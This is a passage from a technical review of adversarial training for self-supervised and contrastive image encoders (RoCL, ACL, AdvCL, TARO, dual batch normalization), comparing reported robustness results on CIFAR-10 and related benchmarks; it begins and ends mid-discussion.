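They also tested pretraining, in the same network and at the same radius. Pretraining on ℓ2 perturbations raised the final robust accuracy from 44.0% to 45.9%, while pretraining on ℓ∞ perturbations, the kind used in the test, gave 43.7%. When the later adversarial training already included the rotation loss, with both losses under attack, pretraining did not help. Robust accuracy was 47.4% and 47.2% with pretraining and 48.1% without. The paper's statement that it found no benefit refers to this last comparison, not to self-supervision in general.

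### Why the results disagree

With an attack that raises both the classification and rotation losses, Hendrycks and colleagues reported a gain of 5.6 points at 8/255, and Kucer and colleagues reported 3.4 points from an almost identical baseline. Both papers found larger gains at larger radii. They disagree about whether the attack has to include the rotation loss. Hendrycks and colleagues found that attacking the classification loss alone worked about as well, and concluded that the rotation loss itself was the crucial component. Kucer and colleagues gained only 1.1 points in their nearest equivalent experiment.

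Several differences in the set-ups could account for this. Hendrycks and colleagues used a wide network and trained on all four rotations of every image, while Kucer and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and one random rotation. Kucer and colleagues also selected the saved version of each network to test by its accuracy on clean validation images, which may have favoured less robust versions. They saw similar trends with a deeper ResNet-34, but neither paper tested the other differences one at a time, so the cause remains unclear. The conclusion can also depend on the test radius, since the clean-rotation version showed a gain of 1.6 points at 3/255 but a loss at 10/255.

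The benefit of pretraining is just as uneven. Jiang and colleagues repeated the Selfie experiment with a ResNet-18 and used TRADES for fine-tuning. Selfie pretraining raised robust accuracy by only half a point on CIFAR-10, compared with almost four in the original experiment, and by 1.7 points on CIFAR-100. A stronger baseline probably explains part of the difference, as it did when Hendrycks and colleagues added rotations to TRADES. It can't explain all of it, because Kucer and colleagues had the weakest baseline of the three and still found a gain of at most 1.9 points. The original experiment also used a larger network, but that may not have helped. When Jiang and colleagues tried their own contrastive pretraining on a much larger network, its gain shrank from 3.5 points to 1.3. They did not report a Selfie result for that network.

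Pretext pretraining helped more when labels were scarce. Jiang and colleagues trained on all the CIFAR-10 images but kept only 1% of the labels, using pseudo-labels for the rest. An existing method for this setting reached 30.5% robust accuracy, and Selfie pretraining raised it to 37.8%. With 10% of the labels, robust accuracy was 50.4% with or without Selfie.

A later variation applies the self-supervised task when the network is in use. *Using Multiple Self-Supervised Tasks Improves Model Robustness* (2022) describes how a defender can try to repair an attacked image. Without the image's true label, the defender can't lower the classification loss directly, but can change the image to lower a self-supervised loss. Earlier work had found that attacks on a classifier also disturb a contrastive loss, and that lowering this loss can undo the attack. The repair defends a finished classifier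 but doesn't make its encoder more robust. A fair test has to let the attacker plan for the repair step.

### What remains when the encoder is frozen

All the gains described so far come from networks that were also trained adversarially with labels, either alongside the pretext task or after it. Freezing the encoder tests the pretext task's contribution more directly. Chen, Liu and colleagues froze their three adversarially pretrained blocks and trained the rest of the network on clean images. Robust accuracy was 18.2% for rotation, 6.3% for Selfie and 2.7% for jigsaw. Training the remaining blocks on adversarial images instead raised it to 45.1%, 37.7% and 32.6%, so most of this robustness depended on the labelled stage. Selfie, the best task after full fine-tuning, was far behind rotation when the blocks were frozen. When they fine-tuned the whole network on clean images, robust accuracy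 fell to 0% for all three tasks.

In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested AP-DPE under AutoAttack, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 8/255. With standard linear probing, AP-DPE reached 16.1% robust accuracy, compared with 42.2% for an encoder from supervised adversarial training. After adversarial full fine-tuning, AP-DPE was ahead, with 48.1% compared with 46.2% for the supervised encoder. An encoder with far less robust features can thus be a slightly better starting point for adversarial training.

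AP-DPE did almost as badly under PGD, at 18.2%, so gradient masking is not the main reason for the low frozen score. Standard accuracy was 78.3%, close to the supervised encoder's 79.8%, so the features separated the classes on clean images. Fan and colleagues blame the mismatch between the pretext tasks and classification. Pretraining defends against perturbations that would make the network misjudge a rotation or misplace a patch. A perturbation that makes the classifier mistake a cat for a dog may leave the animal's orientation clear, in which case the pretext loss does not penalize it.

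The evidence therefore supports using pretext tasks as a modest aid to supervised adversarial training, but not as a replacement for it. Contrastive pretraining, which also needs no labels, did better in the same frozen test. ACL, in which Jiang and colleagues replaced pretext tasks with a contrastive loss, scored 39.1%, and Luo and colleagues later reached 45.0% with a contrastive encoder that had not yet been trained on pseudo-labels.

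## Making adversarial examples without labels

Without labels, the attacker in adversarial training must maximize something other than the classification loss. It can still search with PGD, which works with any loss that has a gradient. Researchers have tried four main objectives: the contrastive loss, the distance from the clean image's features, the distance from a teacher's features, and the similarity to a different image.

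### Attacking an image's identity

Kim and colleagues treat every image as a class of its own. Their "instance-wise" attack perturbs one view of an image so that the encoder confuses it with other images. For two views *t*(*x*) and *t*′(*x*), the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_k e^{s_k^-/\tau}}$$

where *s*⁺ is the similarity between the perturbed view *t*(*x*) + δ and its positive *t*′(*x*), and each *s*ₖ⁻ is its similarity to a negative. The attacker can raise this loss by lowering *s*⁺ or by raising any *s*ₖ⁻.

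Suppose the temperature τ is 0.5, the positive has similarity 0.9, and two negatives, A and B, have similarities 0.3 and 0.1. The loss is −log(6.05/9.09), or about 0.41. An attack then changes the three similarities to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. Making one change at a time shows where the increase comes from:

| | Positive | Negative A | Negative B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
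| Only the positive changes | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Only negative A changes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| Full attack | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.98 |

Most of the increase in loss comes from the drop in the positive's similarity, which adds 0.34 on its own, compared with 0.15 for the change in negative A. This is partly because the positive's similarity changed more and partly because the loss is more sensitive to it. At the starting point, the slope of the loss is 0.67 in size for the positive, 0.40 for negative A and 0.27 for negative B. The positive's slope always equals the sum of the negatives' slopes in size, so with hundreds of negatives, a single one usually has little influence unless it is already close to the anchor.

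### RoCL

RoCL (robust contrastive learning) trains on these instance-wise examples. For each image in a batch of 512, it makes two views with SimCLR's random crops, flips and colour changes. It attacks one view with seven PGD steps at a radius of 8/255, and then updates the encoder and projection head to reduce

$$L_{\mathrm{con}}\big(t(x),\{t'(x),\,t(x)^{\mathrm{adv}}\}\big)+\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{con}}\big(t(x)^{\mathrm{adv}},\{t'(x)\}\big)$$

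Each *L*_con is a contrastive loss with the anchor listed first and its positives in braces. The other images in the batch serve as negatives. The first term pulls the clean view towards both the other view and its own perturbed copy. The second term uses the perturbed copy as the anchor and has a weight λ of 1/256. Training for 1,000 epochs took about 42 hours on two RTX 2080 graphics cards.

Kim and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD at 8/255:

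| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.3% | 0.6% | 57.5% | 0.0% |
| Supervised PGD training | 81.6% | 44.5% | 54.0% | 20.1% |
| TRADES (supervised) | 77.0% | 48.0% | 56.6% | 17.9% |
| RoCL, standard linear probing | 83.7% | 40.3% | 56.1% | 19.3% |
| RoCL, adversarial linear probing | 80.4% | 47.7% | 51.8% | 26.3% |

They concluded that RoCL's robustness is comparable to that of supervised adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this depends on adversarial linear probing, where the labels may account for part of the score. With standard probing, RoCL was 4 points behind supervised PGD training and almost 8 behind TRADES. The claim is also weaker for a ResNet-50. Even with adversarial probing, RoCL reached 45.3%, compared with 46.8% for PGD training and 53.5% for TRADES. RoCL's robust accuracy drops sharply under AutoAttack,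 which the original evaluation did not include.

Starting supervised adversarial training from RoCL's weights did not always help. It raised a ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 46.8% to 50.6% but lowered a ResNet-18's from 44.5% to 40.8%. Adding a contrastive loss during fine-tuning brought the ResNet-18's robust accuracy up to 49.7%.

In *Self-supervised Adversarial Training*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) proposed training an encoder to maximize the mutual information between the features of original and adversarial images. They classified images by their nearest neighbours in feature space. This work predates RoCL, although Kim and colleagues describe RoCL as the first attempt to train a robust network without any labels. RoCL's more distinctive contribution was the attack on instance identity.

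In *C-LEAD*, Ghosh, Kumar and Sur (2025) pretrained a ResNet-50 with a contrastive loss on images perturbed by two attacks. They reported 68.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, much higher than earlier methods, but their evaluation does not support this result. Their undefended ResNet-50 kept 15.6% accuracy under PGD, whereas Kim and colleagues measured 0% for the same kind of network at about the same radius. The defended network also did worse under a one-step attack (55.3%) than under PGD, which should be the stronger attack. Both results suggest that the PGD attack was too weak, and they did not test with AutoAttack. The comparison with RoCL is also wrong. *C-LEAD* lists RoCL at 66.8% under PGD, but that number matches a test in the RoCL paper that used adversarial images made on a different network. RoCL's ResNet-50 scored 43.6% when attacked directly.

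### Which copy of the image to perturb

RoCL perturbs a randomly altered view, which may be a crop covering as little as 8% of the image. An attacker at test time normally perturbs the whole image. Fan and colleagues argue that training should do the same, so their method, AdvCL, leaves the two ordinary views clean and adds the perturbed full image as a third:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L_{\mathrm{con}}\big(t(x),\,t'(x),\,x+\delta\big)$$

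The argument is plausible, but the evidence from RoCL is mixed. When Kim and colleagues used the original image instead of an altered view in their attack, standard accuracy rose from 83.7% to 88.0%. Robust accuracy fell from 40.3% to 36.6% at a radius of 8/255, but rose from 9.6% to 11.8% at 16/255.

Other methods perturb more than one view. Jiang and colleagues' ACL perturbs both views of an image together. Each PGD step moves both views in the direction that increases their shared contrastive loss (*Towards Robust Foundation Models*, ICLR Blogposts). *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) extends a method that averages the features of many crops by perturbing each crop independently.

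### Moving the features away

The attack that Petrov and Kwiatkowska used to measure stability can also supply training images. It ignores other images and maximizes the distance from the clean features:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ d\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)$$

The attack needs to start from a small random δ. At δ = 0 the distance is zero, its smallest possible value, so the gradient gives no direction to follow.

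BYOL has no negatives, so an attack on its loss is also a feature-distance attack, except that it compares the perturbed view with a different view of the same image. Qi and Shah list BYORL, an adversarial version of BYOL, as an example:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ L_{\mathrm{BYOL}}\big(t(x)+\delta,\,t'(x)\big)$$

The reference features can also come from a teacher, a separate network that training leaves unchanged. DeACL, introduced in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (2022), first trains an ordinary SimCLR encoder and uses it as the teacher *f*_T. The attacker then pushes the features of the student, *f*_S, away from the teacher's features for the clean image:

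$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\mathrm{sim}\big(f_S(x+\delta),\,f_T(x)\big)$$

The teacher's features take the place of labels and stay fixed while the student changes. FARE uses the same idea to make CLIP's image encoder more robust.

### Pulling an image towards another

Moving features away from their starting point can waste the perturbation. Every direction away from the positive raises the loss, including directions that lead to no other class. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning*, therefore give the attack a destination. Their method, TARO, picks another image *x*′ from the batch and, in simplified form, solves

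$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x')\big)$$

TARO chooses the target without labels by scoring every other image in the batch. The score adds the similarity between that image's features and the original's to an entropy term, which is meant to favour images that are ambiguous to the network. The aim is to find an image that is different from the original but easy to confuse with it. Choosing targets adds less than 5% to the training time.

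Kim, Ha and colleagues tested TARO with four methods on CIFAR-10, including SimSiam, a relative of BYOL that also has no negatives. These are the results for a ResNet-18 with standard linear probing at 8/255:

| Method | Attack in pretraining | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | Untargeted | 72.7% | 16.2% | 0.0% |
| BYOL | TARO | 84.5% | 31.2% | 22.0% |
| SimSiam | Untargeted | 71.8% | 32.3% | 24.4% |
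| SimSiam | TARO | 74.9% | 44.7% | 36.4% |
| RoCL | Untargeted | 78.1% | 42.9% | 27.2% |
| RoCL | TARO | 80.1% | 45.4% | 28.0% |
| ACL | Untargeted | 80.0% | 39.4% | 36.0% |
| ACL | TARO | 78.5% | 39.7% | 35.8% |

Targets helped a lot in the two methods without negatives. They made almost no difference in RoCL and ACL under AutoAttack, perhaps because the contrastive loss already pulls a perturbed image towards other images.

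The BYOL gain is probably overstated. Kim, Ha and colleagues had to reimplement BYORL, and they note that its developers reported 37.9% robust accuracy with a larger ResNet-34 and the same number of attack steps, which is higher than the 31.2% BYOL reached with TARO. The SimSiam baseline was also a simple adaptation, so differences in the training loss may explain some of the improvement over it.

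Having a target seems to matter more than choosing it carefully. With SimSiam, a random target raised robust accuracy under PGD from 32.3% to 42.9%, and TARO's choice added only 1.9 points. Selecting by entropy alone gave 40.4%, worse than a random choice, while similarity alone gave 44.6%. TARO selected images from confusable classes only moderately more often than chance. For airplanes, a third of the targets were ships or birds, the two classes a supervised network most often confused with airplanes, whereas random selection would give about a fifth.

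The paper also tries to explain why attacks without negatives are weak, using a theorem that they produce smaller perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm than contrastive attacks do in a linear model. This can't be right as stated, because the features of a linear model move furthest when the perturbation reaches the full radius ε, and contrastive attacks can't exceed that radius. A plot of the features is more direct evidence that these attacks are weak. It shows untargeted examples near their clean originals and targeted ones near the class boundaries, but it covers only a few images from three classes.

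### Identity and class are different targets

All these methods are based on the assumption that training an encoder to resist attacks on features or identity also helps it resist attacks on class. The numerical example above shows how this can fail. Suppose the anchor and negative A are different cats, and negative B is a dog. A simple classifier compares the anchor's average similarity to the other two cat images (its positive and negative A) with the anchor's similarity to the dog.

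| | Positive (cat) | Negative A (cat) | Negative B (dog) | Contrastive loss | Cat score | Dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.1 |
| Attack towards the cat | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Attack towards the dog | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.6 |

Suppose an attacker can push the representation of a cat image towards that of another cat or that of a dog. Pushing it towards the other cat raises the contrastive loss more but leaves the classifier's answer unchanged, while pushing it towards the dog makes the classifier wrong. An attacker who maximizes the loss therefore chooses the other cat, and training on such examples may leave the encoder exposed to attacks towards the dog. TARO does not remove the problem, since its target may also belong to the same class as the original image.

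The two objectives overlap in practice, since the repair described earlier works only if attacks on a classifier also disturb a self-supervised loss. *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (2021) tests an attacker that anticipates the repair and also takes the self-supervised loss into account. On CIFAR-10, giving the self-supervised loss more weight made the attack less effective at changing the class, and the most effective attack used the classification loss alone.

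Kim and colleagues tested the link in the other direction by making instance-wise examples on RoCL and evaluating supervised networks on them. The accuracy of a network from supervised PGD training fell to 47.3% on these examples, compared with 69.8% on class-based examples made on RoCL. Doubling the radius left accuracy on the instance-wise examples almost unchanged, at 47.4%, but lowered it to 49.0% on the class-based ones. Something other than the perturbation, such as random crops and colour changes applied before the attack, may therefore have caused most of the drop on the instance-wise examples. If so, that drop is not strong evidence that attacks on identity carry over to class.

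### Comparing attacks under the same training loss

The clearest way to compare attack objectives is to change only the attack and keep the training loss fixed. Kim and colleagues did this with RoCL on CIFAR-10:

| Attack objective | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | 83.7% | 40.3% | 9.6% |
| Mean squared distance | 88.4% | 40.1% | 7.9% |
| Manhattan distance | 84.4% | 21.1% | 1.7% |
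| Cosine similarity | 73.5% | 9.3% | 0.1% |

They concluded that the contrastive loss was the most effective. At the training radius, however, squared distance gave nearly the same robustness and 4.6 points more standard accuracy. Squared distance uses no negatives, so an attack can be useful without them. Among the losses without negatives, the choice of distance made an enormous difference, and the paper does not explain why. Testing with AutoAttack might also change the ranking, because RoCL's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used.

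Petrov and Kwiatkowska's fine-tuning of MoCo v2, described earlier, was part of a similar comparison on ImageNet. Each run trained for ten epochs with the usual contrastive loss and added images from one of three attacks. The targeted attack used the next image in the batch as its target, which is effectively a random choice. The last two columns give the success rate of their cat–dog attack on a linear classifier.

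| Attack in fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Cat–dog attack success, 3 steps | Cat–dog attack success, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 0.0% | 34.2% | 76.4% |
| Towards another image | 60.2% | 17.0% | 18.9% | 76.2% |
| Away from own features | 59.9% | 35.6% | 15.7% | 71.8% |
| Contrastive loss | 57.2% | 64.4% | 15.2% | 71.9% |

The contrastive attack did far better than the others on nearest-neighbour accuracy, which measures whether a perturbed image remains closest to its own original. For the cat–dog classifier, it did no better than the simple feature-distance attack and lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points more. Much of its advantage therefore applied to matching images with their originals and did not carry over to classifying them.

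Targeted attacks did worst here, even when the test was also a targeted attack on the features. This is compatible with the TARO results, because MoCo v2 trains with negatives and TARO's large gains came from methods without them. Ten epochs of fine-tuning may also be too short to show the effect targeted attacks would have over a full training run.

Training with the same three attacks worked less well on MoCo v3, a version built on a vision transformer. Overlap risk fell from 62.8% to between 4.4% and 9.6%, so it became much harder for attackers to make two images trade places in feature space. But the success rate of the cat–dog attack rose from 21.0% to between 22.7% and 38.3% with three steps, and from 90.2% to about 95% with 50. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest that the learning rate may have been too low for the training to take full effect. That could explain a small benefit, but it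 doesn't readily explain why the classifier became easier to fool.

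## Contrastive losses that include adversarial examples

After an attack produces a perturbed view, the trainer must choose which views the encoder should learn to match. The loss can pair the perturbed view with a clean view or another perturbed one, and its negatives can also be clean or perturbed.

### ACL's three variants

Jiang and colleagues built ACL (adversarial contrastive learning) on SimCLR and compared three ways of pairing views. Each starts from the two views that SimCLR makes by random cropping and colour changes.

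The adversarial-to-adversarial variant perturbs both views and trains the encoder to match them, so the encoder never trains on a clean image. The adversarial-to-standard variant perturbs one view and matches it to the other, which stays clean. The dual-stream variant keeps the clean pair alongside the perturbed pair and computes a contrastive loss for each. One step of dual-stream training works like this:

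1. Draw 512 images and make two views of each, *x̃*ᵢ and *x̃*ⱼ.
2. Run five PGD steps to find perturbations δᵢ and δⱼ that together raise the contrastive loss of the perturbed views.
3. Compute the contrastive loss ℓ for the clean views and again for the perturbed views.
4. Add the two losses and update the weights to reduce the total:

$$\mathcal{L}=\ell(\tilde{x}_i,\tilde{x}_j;\,\theta,\theta_{\mathrm{clean}})+\alpha\,\ell(\tilde{x}_i+\delta_i,\tilde{x}_j+\delta_j;\,\theta,\theta_{\mathrm{adv}})$$

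The weight α is 1 by default. Both losses use the same network weights θ but have separate normalization parameters, θ_clean and θ_adv. Unlike RoCL's loss, neither compares a clean view with a perturbed one, so only the shared weights connect the two streams.

Jiang and colleagues used each variant as the starting point for adversarial full fine-tuning of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the TRADES loss and a PGD test:

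| Starting point | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 79.90% | 49.36% |
| SimCLR (no attack in pretraining) | 81.57% | 49.97% |
| Adversarial-to-adversarial | 78.68% | 50.12% |
| Adversarial-to-standard | 80.82% | 52.11% |
| Dual stream | 82.19% | 52.82% |

Perturbing both views gained almost nothing over SimCLR and lowered standard accuracy below that of random weights. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training only on worst-case pairs damages the features. Leaving one view clean raised robust and standard accuracy by about two points each. This supports their explanation, although that variant also had an extra set of normalization parameters. The dual stream added another 0.7 points of robust accuracy and 1.4 points of standard accuracy.

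Pretraining also made fine-tuning faster. The dual-stream network reached 47.4% robust accuracy after one epoch, while a network trained from random weights needed 75 epochs. On CIFAR-100, dual-stream pretraining raised the final robust accuracy from 23.1% to 28.3%, and on CIFAR-10 it helped even more when only 1% of the labels were available.

### Separate normalization for clean and perturbed images

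ResNets contain batch normalization layers, which rescale the network's internal values. For each channel, such a layer computes

$$\hat{x}=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the batch, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. At test time, the layer replaces μ and σ with running averages from training.

Mixing clean and perturbed images can distort these statistics. Suppose a channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, but mean 1 and standard deviation 2 on perturbed ones. An equal mixture has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.66. After normalization, the clean values have mean −0.3 and standard deviation 0.6, and the perturbed values have mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1.2, instead of the intended mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 for each group.

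In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) proposed that clean and adversarial images behave like data from different domains. They trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with labels and tested it with a 2,000-step attack at a radius of 16/255. Training on adversarial images alone gave 39.2% robust accuracy, but adding clean images to each batch reduced it to 20.9%. Using separate batch normalization for the clean and adversarial images raised robust accuracy to 38.3%.

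ACL uses this "dual" batch normalization wherever it trains on both standard and adversarial images. With a single set of batch normalization parameters, robust accuracy after fine-tuning was 35.6% for adversarial-to-standard and 40.1% for the dual stream, both below the 49.4% reached when starting from random weights.

The frozen encoder's accuracy also depends heavily on which of the two sets it uses, even though the convolutional filters are the same in both cases. With standard linear probing, the dual-stream encoder had 91.0% standard and 0.2% robust accuracy with the clean set, compared with 79.8% and 30.3% with the adversarial set. Training the linear classifier on adversarial images raised robust accuracy to 44.2% with the adversarial set but only to 0.3% with the clean set.

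After full fine-tuning, however, the choice made little difference. Robust accuracy was 52.4% starting from the clean set and 52.8% starting from the adversarial set. An encoder with no measurable robustness was therefore almost as good a starting point as one with a fair amount, so the fine-tuned scores in the table above are a poor measure of how robust the pretrained features were.

Later work challenged the explanation based on separate statistics. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, a different team from the one behind TRADES, separated the statistics (μ and σ) from the learned scale and shift (γ and β). They trained a ResNet-18 with labels on clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images. These are the results at 8/255, using the adversarial set wherever there were two:

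| Statistics | Scale and shift | Clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.1% | 49.8% | 7.0% |
| Separate | Separate | 82.8% | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| Shared | Separate | 81.9% | 51.0% | 44.6% |
| Separate | Shared | 85.5% | 49.4% | 43.0% |

Separating either the statistics or the scale and shift was enough to restore most of the robustness. At a radius of 16/255, the scale and shift mattered more than the statistics. Separating only the scale and shift gave 23.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as separating everything, while separating only the statistics gave 10.6%. In another test at that radius, normalizing adversarial images with clean statistics, and clean images with adversarial statistics, made almost no difference.

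Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network is learning two tasks, one for clean accuracy and one for robustness, and needs some separate parameters for each. This fits the behaviour of ACL's frozen encoder, but they tested supervised training, and a contrastive loss may behave differently. Their first row also shows that PGD can greatly overstate robustness. The network with fully shared normalization looked almost as robust as the others under PGD, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 7%.

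*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out a practical drawback of dual normalization, which is that nothing indicates at test time whether an image is clean or adversarial. By default, ACL uses the adversarial set for every image, which lowered standard accuracy by 11 points in the frozen test above.

*Adversarial Momentum-Contrastive Pre-Training* (Xu, Li and Yang, 2020) builds on MoCo, which stores features from recent batches and uses them as negatives. Its method, AMOC, also separates the negatives, keeping one store for clean images and another for adversarial ones. Half of the loss is the ordinary MoCo loss on clean images. The other half matches a perturbed view to a clean view of the same image, with stored adversarial features as the negatives. Xu and colleagues argue that earlier methods needed large batches and long training to learn consistent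 features because adversarial examples change as the network changes.

AMOC outperformed ACL at the same batch sizes and numbers of epochs, but the reason may be its higher weight decay (a penalty on large weights) rather than its stores. AMOC used a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, whereas ACL used 10⁻⁶. *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* reports that the same increase in the adversarial stage of DeACL raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.8% to 45.3%.

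### AdvCL

Fan and colleagues wanted an encoder that stays robust with standard linear probing, so that users would not need to repeat adversarial training for each task. Their method, AdvCL, perturbs the whole image, as described in the previous section. It also adds a high-frequency view and uses pseudo-labels to reduce the mismatch between pretraining and classification.

The high-frequency view keeps edges and fine texture but removes broad areas of light and colour. AdvCL applies a Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves, and deletes every component within a distance of 8 from the centre of the spectrum, where the lowest frequencies are. This removes about a fifth of the components of a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image. The inverse transform turns the rest back into an image, *x*_high. Fan and colleagues chose this view because earlier work had linked high frequencies both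 to good generalization and to the changes that attackers make.

The pseudo-labels come from a separate, already trained encoder. AdvCL computes that encoder's features for every training image, groups them into *K* clusters and uses the cluster number *c* as a label. The full objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}L_{\mathrm{con}}\big(t(x),t'(x),x+\delta,x_{\mathrm{high}}\big)+\lambda\max_{\delta'}L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(\phi(f(x+\delta')),c\big)\Big]$$

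where φ is a linear classifier and both perturbations stay within the radius. In the contrastive term, each of the four views serves as the anchor in turn, with the other three as its positives. The second term is ordinary adversarial training with cluster numbers in place of human labels. AdvCL's final version averages this term over five classifiers, with 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500 clusters.

On CIFAR-10 with standard linear probing, AdvCL reached 42.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 39.1% for ACL and 42.2% for an encoder from supervised adversarial training. Evaluating with PGD overstated AdvCL's lead over the supervised encoder, at 50.5% to 44.4%. After adversarial full fine-tuning, AdvCL was only half a percentage point ahead of ACL under AutoAttack.

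Fan and colleagues also changed the views while keeping the pseudo-labels. These are the results with standard linear probing and a PGD test:

| Views in the contrastive loss | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One perturbed crop, one clean crop | 77.1% | 42.1% |
| Two perturbed crops | 73.1% | 42.5% |
| Two perturbed crops, two clean crops | 74.2% | 43.5% |
| Perturbed whole image, two clean crops | 80.2% | 50.2% |
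| Same, plus low-frequency view | 79.8% | 49.5% |
| Same, plus high-frequency view | 80.9% | 50.5% |

Perturbing the whole image accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the high-frequency view adds only 0.3 points of robust accuracy. The whole image also does not undergo SimCLR's heavy cropping and colour distortion, so the gain may come from milder augmentation, which a later method, DynACL, varies directly. In RoCL, however, replacing the altered view with the original image lowered robust accuracy at 8/255. AdvCL keeps two altered views alongside the whole image, so its encoder still has the difficult matching task that contrastive learning needs.

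### How much did ImageNet contribute?

AdvCL's clustering encoder was trained on ImageNet, giving AdvCL indirect access to far more images than ACL or the supervised baseline. When Luo and colleagues replaced it with a SimCLR encoder trained only on CIFAR-10, AdvCL's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 42.57% to 37.46%, slightly below the 37.62% they measured for ACL. Its standard accuracy fell from 80.85% to 73.23%. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of replacement lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.8% to 15.5%.

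On this evidence, AdvCL's small lead over supervised training on CIFAR-10 depended on extra data. But Fan and colleagues had tried almost the same replacement and found hardly any loss:

| Source of the clusters | Clusters | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pseudo-labels | – | 77.7% | 48.9% |
| SimCLR on CIFAR-10 | 10 | 80.3% | 50.1% |
| SimCLR on ImageNet | 10 | 79.9% | 50.1% |
| SimCLR on ImageNet | Five sizes | 80.9% | 50.5% |

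The choice of attack can't explain the disagreement about clean accuracy. Luo and colleagues' version, with clusters from CIFAR-10, scored 73.2% on clean images, while Fan and colleagues reached 77.7% without pseudo-labels. Some other part of the training or evaluation must have differed. Overfitting is one possible explanation, since Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* that AdvCL overfitted severely over its original 1,000 epochs and did better with 400.

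ImageNet therefore probably contributes less than the five points that Luo and colleagues measured. It could still contribute more than it appears to in Fan and colleagues' comparison, because they used PGD, and AdvCL scores almost 8 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack.

### False negatives and identity confusion

False negatives, which are negatives that share the anchor's class, remain a problem in adversarial training. In ACL, a batch of 512 gives each anchor 1,022 negatives, and on CIFAR-10 about 102 of them are false. Gupta and colleagues gradually removed likely false negatives during training and reported an average gain of about 5% across RoCL and ACL.

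Yu and colleagues identified another conflict, which they call identity confusion. Suppose an attack moves the features of a dog photograph next to those of a truck. The contrastive loss pushes the clean dog away from the truck but also pulls it towards its perturbed copy, which is now beside the truck, so the two effects partly cancel out. Ordinary augmentation causes less of this conflict because it isn't designed to make one image resemble another.

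Their asymmetric InfoNCE loss offers two remedies. The first treats the perturbed copy as an "inferior positive" that attracts the clean image only weakly. For clean features *z* and adversarial features *z*′, it uses the similarity

$$\mathrm{sim}^{\alpha}(z,z')=\alpha\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(z,z')+(1-\alpha)\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(z',z)$$

The bar means that training adjusts only the first argument and holds the second fixed. Both terms have the same value, so α doesn't affect the similarity, only how the pull is divided between the two images. At α = 0.5, each image receives half the pull. At α = 0.2, the clean image receives 20% and the perturbed copy 80%.

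At α = 1, only the clean images moved, and all the features collapsed to a single point. This supports the idea that perturbed copies can pull clean images together. Values of α below 0.5 improved on the symmetric loss, but performance began to drop when α was below 0.2, so the clean image should still move a little. Yu and colleagues' final version starts with a low α and raises it towards 0.5 as the perturbed copies move closer to their originals.

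Their second remedy treats the perturbed copy as a "hard negative" for other images. It multiplies each negative's term in the loss by exp(*s*/τ), where *s* is the pair's similarity and τ is the temperature, so the loss pushes the most similar pairs apart more strongly. At τ = 0.5, a negative with similarity 0.6 normally counts 2.7 times as much as one with similarity 0.1, and the extra weight raises this to 7.4 times.

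Used alone, this would repel false negatives especially strongly, because images of the same class tend to be similar. The loss therefore subtracts an estimate of the false negatives' contribution. If a tenth of all images share the anchor's class, the loss treats a tenth of the negatives as false and uses the anchor's own positives to estimate how similar those negatives are to the anchor.

Yu and colleagues put the new loss into RoCL and AdvCL and tested them on CIFAR-10 with linear probing and 20-step PGD:

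| Loss | RoCL, clean | RoCL, PGD | AdvCL, clean | AdvCL, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8% | 39.0% | 81.4% | 51.0% |
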